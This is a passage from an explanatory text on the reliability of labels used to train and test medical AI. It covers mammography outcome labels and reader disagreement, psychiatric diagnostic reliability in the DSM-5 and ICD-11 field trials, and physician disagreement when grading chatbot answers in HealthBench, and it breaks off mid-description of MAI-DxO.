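A Yale thesis on the same project, Howard (1994), *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, gives sensitivities from 37% to 85%, presumably because it used a stricter definition of a positive reading. The radiologists with high sensitivity often recommended further tests for many healthy women too, so part of the variation came from different thresholds. The outcomes were needed to tell whether a radiologist was better at spotting cancer or just more willing to recall women.

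The test set was enriched, with cancer in 18% of the women. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, measured variation in ordinary English screening between 2012 and 2014. Two readers independently judged the mammograms of each of 401,682 women. They agreed on whether to recall the woman in 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later screens, when they usually had earlier mammograms for comparison. Most of these agreements were decisions not to recall. By the published counts, when at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, both did in only 47% of cases.

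Of all these women, 6,856 had a cancer that doctors found at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. The two readers agreed on 90% of them. Both readers recalled 47%, neither recalled 43%, and only one recalled the remaining 10%. In nearly half of the cases where the readers agreed, they had therefore both cleared a woman who later turned out to have cancer.

Kappa was about 0.8 for the women with cancer and 0.5 to 0.6 for the others, even though the readers agreed less often about the women with cancer. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to kappa's dependence on prevalence and advise against using kappa in screening.

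### How researchers build an outcome label

When readers recall a woman and a biopsy confirms cancer, researchers label her mammogram "cancer". For everyone else, they have to wait for follow-up. A cancer diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, often because the woman has noticed a symptom, is called an interval cancer. Researchers count it as a possible miss and change the label on her earlier mammogram to "cancer". If a woman reaches the end of follow-up without a diagnosis, they label her mammogram "no cancer".

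Researchers choose different lengths of follow-up. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, accepted studies with as little as 12 months of follow-up. A Norwegian study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, counts interval cancers for 24 months. British researchers often use 39 months, which covers the three years between screens and includes cancers found at the next screen.

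The definition of a positive case has a large effect on a model's score. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The table shows the system's sensitivity under three definitions. The middle row and the counts of cancers flagged are calculated from the published percentages.

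| Cancers that count as positive | Number | Flagged by the system | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found at the screen | 876 | 800 | 91% |
| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | 884 | 73% |
| Also cancers found at the next screen | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54% |

The system gave the same answers in every row. In the first row, a cancer could be found at screening only if at least one of the two human readers had recalled the woman. Their combined sensitivity, before any discussion of whom to recall, is therefore 100% by definition, and no model can exceed it.

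### Cancers that are visible in hindsight

An interval cancer may have been visible on the screening mammogram, hidden, or not yet there. Reviewers re-examine the earlier image to find out which, but their findings depend on what they already know.

Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 73 women whose cancers were too small to feel and had shown up on a later mammogram. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw evidence of it in 30 women (41%). With the later mammogram beside the earlier one, reviewers saw evidence in another 25, bringing the total to 75%.

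In most of those 25 women, the only sign was an asymmetric density, an area that looks whiter in one breast than in the other. Harvey and colleagues concluded that overlooking such a sign is not necessarily a true error. Healthy women have asymmetric breasts too, and a reviewer who looks only at women with cancer never sees them. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have a cancer that will show up later, and a faint asymmetry is visible in 3 of the 10 and in 5% of the healthy women. A reader who recalled every woman with an asymmetry would find 3 more cancers and send about 50 healthy women for tests. If the reader cleared all these women instead, the 3 missed cancers would look like mistakes in hindsight, even though clearing them might have been a sensible policy.

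Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can follow all the proper procedures and still fail to see an abnormality that is apparent in retrospect.

Later researchers have tried to limit hindsight bias. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewers read the mammograms of women with interval cancers mixed with 90 normal ones, so they could not assume that every mammogram had something to find. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewers looked at the screening mammogram before the one that led to the diagnosis and sorted the cancers into those not visible, those with minimal signs too subtle to count as missed, and those a reader had missed or misinterpreted.

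The group of cancers between "missed" and "not missed" can be large. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* covers 1,225 women with screen-detected cancers. Looking back at the mammograms from the previous round, reviewers classified 22% of the cancers as missed, 32% as showing minimal signs, and 46% as not missed. The reviewers knew about the cancers, so 22% is probably an overestimate.

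An outcome label omits these distinctions because it records whether the woman had cancer, not whether her mammogram showed it. *Establishing a gold standard for test sets* points out that some cancers are invisible on a mammogram, while some harmless findings need further tests. A reader can therefore be right to clear a woman who has cancer or to recall one who doesn't, which makes the outcome a poor standard for judging an individual reader.

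### Why a model can outperform the readers

The same feature is an advantage for training a model. With outcome labels, the training set can include mammograms that both readers cleared but that came from women who later had an interval cancer. If those images share a faint pattern, the model can learn it even if no radiologist uses it, and the cancers it finds this way count as successes in the test.

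Against the 39-month outcomes, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the cancers found at the next screen. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. In this group of women, that means about 208 more cancers detected and about 1,000 more false alarms. The system added about five false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with about six for each cancer the first reader found, so a lower threshold alone probably doesn't explain its advantage.

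Some of these successes may have been luck. When the system flagged an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact lesion only 58%.

Radiologists may also reject a correct warning. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with the same system for 45,602 women at two London centres. In cases that needed arbitration, pairs of readers then decided whether to recall the woman. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers. Afterwards, only 8.8% were marked for recall, compared with 5.9% when both original readers were human. Overall sensitivity was almost the same, at 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without.

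The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer it flagged and they dismissed. Arbitration also removed many false alarms, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But if Warren and colleagues had used the arbitrators' decisions as the reference standard, as Google used adjudicated grades for retinal photographs, all 84 flags would have counted as the AI's mistakes.

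### Randomised trials

Studies of old mammograms can't show what would have happened if doctors had acted on a model's advice. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

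Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
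| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be chance, although Lund University's headline refers to "fewer missed cancer cases".

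The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. Chance may explain part of the mismatch between these differences. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found later, at the next screen or after it, so those women were diagnosed earlier, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. If AI is mainly finding cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screen.

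In a newer Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, researchers used AI to select 1,315 women who had clear mammograms but seemed to be at high risk, then compared those who had an MRI scan with those who did not. Hall (2026) describes the results, which appeared in November, in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. Over 27 months, the researchers counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the groups were about equal in size, these rates represent roughly 3 and 17 women, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

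The trial shows that MRI helped the women the software selected, but because the software chose the women in both groups, the trial does not directly test whether it selects better than another method would. The researchers compare their results with those of DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with the densest breasts. DENSE prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 19.4 in their trial. This favours the software, but the two trials studied different populations.

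### Limits of outcome labels

Doctors rarely biopsy women whom the readers have cleared, so "no cancer" means that nobody has found one yet. In the English data, about 10% of the women whom Quinn and colleagues counted as free of cancer had no results from the next screen. Undetected cancers favour the readers when a model is tested on old data. If the model flags a small, slow-growing cancer that no reader noticed, and the cancer stays hidden throughout follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm. A reader who noticed the same cancer would have sent the woman for a biopsy, which would have confirmed it.

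Longer follow-up finds more of the cancers that were present but undetected at the original mammogram. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a mammogram as free of cancer only after two further clear screening rounds, which could take up to six years. But longer follow-up also includes cancers that did not exist at the time of the original mammogram. Of the 2,001 cancers in the study by Kelly and colleagues, 39% were found only at the next screen, and no reader or model could have found all of them three years earlier.

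Overdiagnosis, which Adamson and Welch described for melanoma, also makes the labels inconsistent, because the outcome label can still depend on the reader's decision. If a reader recalls a woman with a harmless cancer, her mammogram is labelled "cancer" after the biopsy, but if the reader clears her and the lesion never causes problems, the same mammogram may be labelled "no cancer".

The labels are also old by the time they are complete. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold using mammograms from about 2016. When they ran it at two London services in 2023, without letting it affect the women's care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. England's EDITH trial of AI in screening will face a similar delay in completing its labels. The trial will involve nearly 700,000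 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A woman who joins in 2029 will not be due for her next routine screen until about 2032.

A biopsy result also depends on a pathologist's interpretation. The pathologists in Elmore's study agreed with the expert panel less often on DCIS than on invasive cancer, so an outcome label is less reliable when "cancer" includes DCIS.

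## Psychiatric diagnosis: labels with no external test

Psychiatrists diagnose depression, schizophrenia and most other mental disorders from what patients say and how they behave. Researchers can check a mammogram reading against a biopsy or a later diagnosis, but when two psychiatrists disagree, there is usually no scan or blood test that can show who is right.

The definitions come from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). In the 1970s, a joint research project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. The DSM's third edition, published in 1980, introduced explicit criteria to make diagnoses more consistent. *Reliability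 of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall kappa of 0.72 for that edition's field trials.

That figure probably overstates the agreement. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the 1980 trials measured agreement on groups of disorders, so two clinicians who chose different disorders from the same group counted as agreeing.

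### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, were more demanding. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes how 279 clinicians assessed 2,246 patients at 11 academic centres. More than 86% of the patients had two interviews, with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. The researchers wanted a gap long enough to make the second diagnosis independent, but short enough that few patients would recover or develop a new disorder. Neither clinician knew the patient's earlier diagnoses. Both interviewed in their usual way and then recorded the patient's symptoms on a computer checklist.

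*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and 8 in children. The lowest was −0.03, for a proposed diagnosis of self-injury in children, and the highest was 0.78, for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia. For major depression, kappa was 0.28 in both adults and children. Kappas at the four adult sites that studied it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42.

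At one of those sites, in Houston, kappa was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed major depression in 36% of the clinic's patients. If the first and second clinicians diagnosed it equally often, the chance that the second would confirm the first one's diagnosis was

share diagnosed + kappa × (1 − share diagnosed) = 36% + 0.25 × 64% = 52%

When the first clinician had not diagnosed depression, the second still did so 27% of the time.

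The definition of major depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new criteria cannot explain this. Regier and colleagues attribute much of it to patients with several disorders at once. A patient in Houston might have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. One clinician might record all four diagnoses, while another decides that PTSD accounts for everything. They would then agree about PTSD, which had a kappa of 0.69 at this site, and disagree about the other three. Both might have heard the same story and understood it the same way, so neither is necessarily wrong about the patient.

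Regier and colleagues call a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results appeared, objected to such lenient standards and noted that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

### Two clinicians in one interview

Reed and colleagues tested the draft guidelines for ICD-11 on 1,806 patients in 13 countries. Two clinicians attended each interview. One asked the questions, while the other observed and could add questions at the end. They recorded their diagnoses separately. The table compares the kappas with those from the DSM-5 trials.

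| Diagnosis | DSM-5, separate interviews | ICD-11, shared interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Depression | 0.28 | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.49 |

A shared interview raises agreement because both clinicians hear the same answers. The observer may also guess from the questions what the interviewer suspects. Two other features of the trial could also have raised agreement: the clinicians knew which groups of disorders they had to assess, and 55% of the patients were in hospital, where disorders tend to be more severe and so easier to recognise.

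Reed and colleagues chose this design to test whether the guidelines were clear, and they warn against comparing their kappas with those for DSM-5. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that the published ICD-11 manual states that field studies have confirmed its reliability. The results from shared interviews support that claim for the guidelines, but not for diagnoses by clinicians who see the patient separately. A label in a hospital record often comes from one clinician's interview on one day, so the DSM-5 results are a better guide to how consistent such labels are.

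The design doesn't explain every difference, since agreement on PTSD was lower in the shared interviews. ICD-11 had narrowed the definition to patients who re-experience the traumatic event as if it were happening now, and clinicians seem to have found this requirement hard to apply. The DSM-5 figure also came from two sites that treat military veterans, where clinicians see a lot of PTSD.

### Answers, questions and criteria

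Two interviews with the same patient can lead to different diagnoses because the patient gives different answers, or because the clinicians ask different questions or apply the criteria differently to the same information. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010), in *Moving Toward DSM-5*, argue that earlier trials based on a single interview missed differences between interviewers and day-to-day changes in patients' answers. Psychiatric Times' *Inter-Rater Reliability in Psychiatric Diagnosis* adds that clinicians differ in interviewing skill, how many criteria they ask about, and whether they have information from anyone besides the patient.

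Standardised interviews reduce the second problem by giving every interviewer the same structure. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 studies in which patients had such an interview twice. The average kappa for mental disorders was 0.65, and NovoPsych's *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health* gives about 0.63 for depressive disorders. The depression figure is more than twice the DSM-5 one, so uneven questioning probably causes much of the disagreement in ordinary interviews, although the studies also differed in their patients and settings.

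Boberg and colleagues used written cases, which removed differences in what doctors asked and how patients answered. They gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries up to two of nine cases each and asked them to choose from 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the previous edition. Two doctors with the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience did not agree significantly more often than those with fewer than five.

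Nearly all the doctors recognised a case of bipolar disorder (94%) and one of obsessive–compulsive disorder (92%). But on a case that the researchers had written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. On another such case, 45% diagnosed a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Using the most common diagnosis as the label would therefore have given both cases a different label from the researchers' own.

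ICD-10 has a hierarchy in which some disorders take precedence over others, and many doctors seem to have based their diagnosis on the most noticeable symptom instead. If the researchers applied the hierarchy correctly, those doctors made an error under the manual's rules. No test could have shown this, because the rules determine the right answer.

Boberg and colleagues think that agreement is probably even lower in ordinary practice, since real patients do not give every clinician the same information. Their choice of cases makes this less certain. Four of the nine involved schizophrenia or a related disorder, partly because earlier research had found these difficult. The ICD-11 clinicians, who had recently practised using the guidelines, agreed much more often about real patients with schizophrenia.

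### Reliability and validity

Clinicians could agree perfectly on a diagnosis that is still useless. Two nurses with thermometers will nearly always agree on who has a fever, but fever can come from influenza, malaria or many other diseases, which need different treatments. Researchers call agreement between clinicians reliability, and they call a diagnosis valid if it picks out people who have something important in common.

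Regier and colleagues list the usual evidence that a diagnosis is valid: the disorder has clear boundaries, follows a similar course in different patients, responds to the same treatment, runs in families, and goes with particular laboratory findings. Poor reliability makes all of these harder to demonstrate. If about half of the patients diagnosed with depression would not get the same diagnosis at a second interview, the group is unlikely to respond to treatment in the same way.

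Improving validity can reduce reliability. Under ICD-11, clinicians are asked to distinguish unexpected panic attacks from those set off by another disorder, such as a phobia. This may make panic disorder a more valid category, but its kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.74 in the ICD-10 trial. The older trial used case conferences, which tend to raise agreement, so the new distinction may not account for the whole difference.

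### What psychiatric AI learns to predict

The easiest label to collect for a depression model is a questionnaire score. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) describes a common questionnaire, the PHQ-8, on which people report how often they have had each of eight symptoms over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for further assessment. The PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of self-harm.

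A model that perfectly predicts scores on a depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-8 has learned what people would write on a short form. This could be useful when nobody has filled one in, but it is not a diagnosis. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares several ways of instructing a language model to rate 189 recorded interviews with people who had already completed the PHQ-8. One instruction was to count any symptom the person had not discussed as absent, while another was to use every cue, including tone and avoidance. The first rests on the same assumption developers make when they treat a blank radiograph label as negative. The study's conclusion, stated in its title, suggests that a good match with the questionnaire may depend heavily on how the developer sets up the rating.

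The scores can also be wrong. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from people's conversations with an AI. A second language model found direct evidence against the score in 10.1% of the conversations, and in 33.3% of those where the score indicated minimal depression. About 7% of people gave the same answer to every question. The second model may have made mistakes too, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many labels are wrong.

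Psychiatrists sometimes agree with a model rather than with the label. In *DepressLLM* (2025), two people with PHQ-9 scores of 5 and 6 were labelled depressed, although the usual threshold is 10. The model predicted a score of 0 for both, and two psychiatrists also judged them normal. One comment was that the questionnaire had probably captured symptoms unrelated to mood. But the psychiatrists were judging the same accounts as the model and commenting on its answers, so they may have missed the same things or been influenced by those answers.

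Labels set by psychiatrists can still depend on a questionnaire. *MF-GCN* (2025) detects depression from eye movements, faces and voices. Two psychiatrists set what the paper calls the "ground truth", relying mainly on the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

Diagnosis codes from medical records come closer to what clinicians decide in practice, but they are subject to the same disagreement found in the DSM-5 trials. If a model reproduced the Houston clinicians' diagnoses of depression perfectly, a second clinician would still confirm only about half of them. The codes may also omit a disorder that a clinician considered part of another, as with depression and PTSD.

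Structured interviews give more consistent labels but take up trained interviewers' time. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a language model rated the symptoms of people at risk of schizophrenia from interview transcripts. Its ratings matched human ratings about as closely as human raters typically match each other. It usually did better with semi-structured interviews than with open conversations, where it tended to underestimate symptoms the patient had not mentioned. This agreement with human raters suggests that the model could replace some of them, but it does not show that the ratings are valid, meaning that they predict who will develop schizophrenia.

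*LongCounsel-8* avoids uncertain labels by using simulated patients. Its developers fix the symptom scores for each counselling session before a language model generates the conversation, so the labels are correct by design. But a high score on this test shows only that a model can recognise symptoms as another model portrays them.

### Predicting outcomes or symptoms instead

A developer could skip the diagnosis and predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will need hospital care or improve on a particular drug. Clinicians who disagree about whether a patient has schizophrenia can still agree that the patient spent the following month in hospital. Outcomes can also test a diagnosis's validity, because a diagnosis that predicts none of them is of little use. But treatment affects outcomes, as it does with early breast cancer, and a hospital stay depends on doctors' decisions and available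 beds as well as the illness.

Another option is to predict the severity of each symptom. People who score 9 and 10 on the PHQ-8 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although they may differ by one point on one question. Predicting the score avoids exaggerating that difference. Regier and colleagues also favour adding measures of symptoms that cut across diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III* tested such measures by having patients complete them before both interviews.

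Clinicians still need diagnoses. Of two people with the same PHQ-8 score, one may have major depression and the other bipolar disorder, which call for different drugs. A predicted risk of hospital admission can likewise show that a patient needs help without showing which treatment to try. Diagnoses also give clinicians a short way to tell patients and colleagues what seems to be wrong. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* explains that the World Health Organization designed ICD-11 to be useful in the clinic as well as scientifically valid.

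Later symptoms can settle some diagnostic disputes. If a patient diagnosed with major depression later has a manic episode, the diagnosis changes to bipolar disorder. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that the trials did not measure how much reliability improves when the same clinician follows a patient as the illness develops. It also notes that the psychiatrists Robins and Guze used an "undiagnosed" category for patients whose first symptoms were ambiguous, so that doctors would examine them again. Developers could take their labels from the diagnosis a year later and mark unsettled cases as undiagnosed, but they would have to wait for the labels and would lose patients who never came back.

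## Written medical answers: physicians grading AI

A psychiatrist chooses a diagnosis from a fixed list of disorders, but a chatbot asked about a symptom could give many different acceptable answers. Researchers often have physicians judge these answers, so the physicians are reading the AI's writing instead of a patient's scan or slide.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of this kind. It contains 5,000 realistic healthcare conversations, according to UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped write the scoring criteria and check the automatic grading. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the answer follows instructions.

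Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A language model grades each answer against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language. If it does only the first two, it scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. If another grader rejects the question about symptoms as too vague, the score drops to 50%.

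### The grader and the physicians

To check its grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these judgements. Each one records whether a physician thought an answer met one of 34 general criteria. A "case" is one answer paired with one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the 29,511 cases.

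The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa is only about 0.36. That is slightly higher than the kappa for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, though the tasks are very different.

OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with the physicians using macro F1. This metric averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot do well by marking nearly everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

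This is a modest standard, given how often the physicians disagreed. The grader's mistakes may also do more harm than a physician's. The individual habits of 186 physicians partly cancel out over thousands of answers. But if a single grader marks every answer and tends to score long ones too high, for example, every model that writes at length will benefit.

Later tests have had mixed results. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, checked its graders on 52 of the original English cases. They had an F1 of about 0.67 against the physicians, compared with 0.73 between physicians. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, two groups of physicians marked the same kind of criteria. One group was mostly residents, who are still training, and the other was mostly more senior doctors. An automatic grader based on GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other,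 so a grader's score depends partly on which physicians it is compared with.

Disagreements over single criteria can add up to large differences in an answer's score. In the Japanese test, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of individual judgements, with a kappa of 0.51, but the total scores they gave the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. The score for any one answer is therefore unreliable, though averaging over many conversations makes a model's overall score much steadier.

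### Dividing up the variation

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to study why the physicians disagreed. This method divides the variation in a set of numbers among its possible sources. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the labels, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.18.

The labels could vary partly because some physicians are consistently stricter than others, and partly because answers meet some criteria much more often than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

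The small share for physicians means that differences in how strictly they marked were not the main cause of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Training physicians to be equally lenient would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

The 81.8% is a remainder that mixes three things, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the case itself. It therefore can't be read as the share of variation caused by disagreement, though they come close to reading it that way when they describe it as noise in the physicians' judgements.

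The first is real differences between cases. Suppose an answer tells someone with stroke symptoms to wait until Monday, and both physicians mark "advises emergency care" as not met. If most answers meet that criterion, both labels are far from its average, and neither the criterion nor a physician's strictness explains the difference. The labels add to the remainder even though the physicians agree.

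Physicians can also differ in ways that depend on the case. One might insist on an ambulance for chest pain but accept a call to the doctor for a child's fever, while another does the reverse. They could be equally strict on average and still disagree about both patients. Finally, a physician might grade the same answer differently on another day, which is intraobserver variation.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% comes from real differences between cases. If a proportion p of physicians would mark a case as met, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance within that case is half that, p(1 − p). A disagreement rate of about 22% therefore implies a variance of about 0.11 within cases, roughly 60% of the total of 0.18. The other 40% is variation between cases. The criterion accounts for at most 16 of those 40 percentage points, so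 more than 20 points of the 81.8% probably reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

Most of the remainder is still disagreement, and very little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter overall. But the data cannot separate case-specific differences between physicians from a physician's own inconsistency, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of breast biopsies with atypia. Their estimate is little more than a guess, because atypia is unusually hard to diagnose consistently.

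Test designers could average out inconsistency by collecting more judgements per case but, as with the skin photographs, this would not remove a real difference of opinion.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. No medical specialty clearly stood out. Criteria requiring a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but criterion wording and answer length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. A model using simple features like these had an AUC of 0.58, and one using a numerical summary of the full text had 0.485, no better than guessing. Disagreement on retinal photographs was much easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.78.

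Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because quality was measured as the share of physicians who marked the answer as meeting the criteria. When two physicians disagree about an answer, the share moves towards 50%.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern came from tags that physicians had separately agreed on for some conversations. The tags record whether a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, or whether the only uncertainty was medical, meaning more information from the user would not settle it.

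| Tag on the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. They were 28.0 / 72.0, or 0.39, when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and 13.2 / 86.8, or 0.15, when there was no uncertainty. The odds were about 2.55 times as high with missing context or ambiguous wording as with no uncertainty.

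Medical uncertainty made no difference here, although ambiguous biopsies and photographs divided the experts in earlier examples. These physicians were deciding whether an answer met a criterion, rather than making a diagnosis. Two physicians who would diagnose a patient differently can easily agree that a chatbot should have admitted it was unsure, so the result does not show that physicians agree about ambiguous patients.

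Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in the missing information would reduce disagreement. If better questions brought the disagreement rate for the poorly specified cases down to 13.2%, the number of disputed cases in the table would fall from about 1,640 to 1,130, a reduction of 31%. The benefit could be this large even though the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. That figure measures how well the tags predict which individual cases will be disputed, and they predict this badly because physicians agreed on most of the poorly specified cases too (72%).

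That is the best case, and it assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement. Nobody tested this by adding the information and having physicians grade the answers again. The poorly specified conversations may have had criteria that were harder to judge, such as whether the answer asked the right follow-up questions. A second set of tags, on 3,230 cases, partly supports the conclusion but suggests a smaller benefit. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough.

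Better-specified questions would also make the test less realistic. People often leave out important details when they ask about their health, and a good answer may need to ask for them. If test developers fill in every gap, physicians will probably agree more often, but the test will no longer measure whether a model identifies what is missing. It might be better to keep the incomplete questions and make the criteria more precise, for example by listing the details an answer must ask for. This might help even though the criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, because that figure compares the 34 existing criteria with each other, and they may all be similarly vague.

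### MAI-DxO and cases with a known diagnosis

Much of this disagreement disappears if researchers use cases with a known final diagnosis. Microsoft did this to test MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it described in a *Science* paper on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without it. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

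*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test worked. The system or physician started with a few sentences about the patient and then asked questions or ordered tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and released the relevant findings. In MAI-DxO, a single language model played five roles, including one that proposed diagnoses, one that argued against the leading diagnosis and one that tried to limit costs.

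In that version, another language model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether the final answer matched the published diagnosis. It used a five-point scale written by physicians and counted a score of 4 or 5 as correct. A 4 meant that the answer named the right disease but missed a secondary detail, and the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

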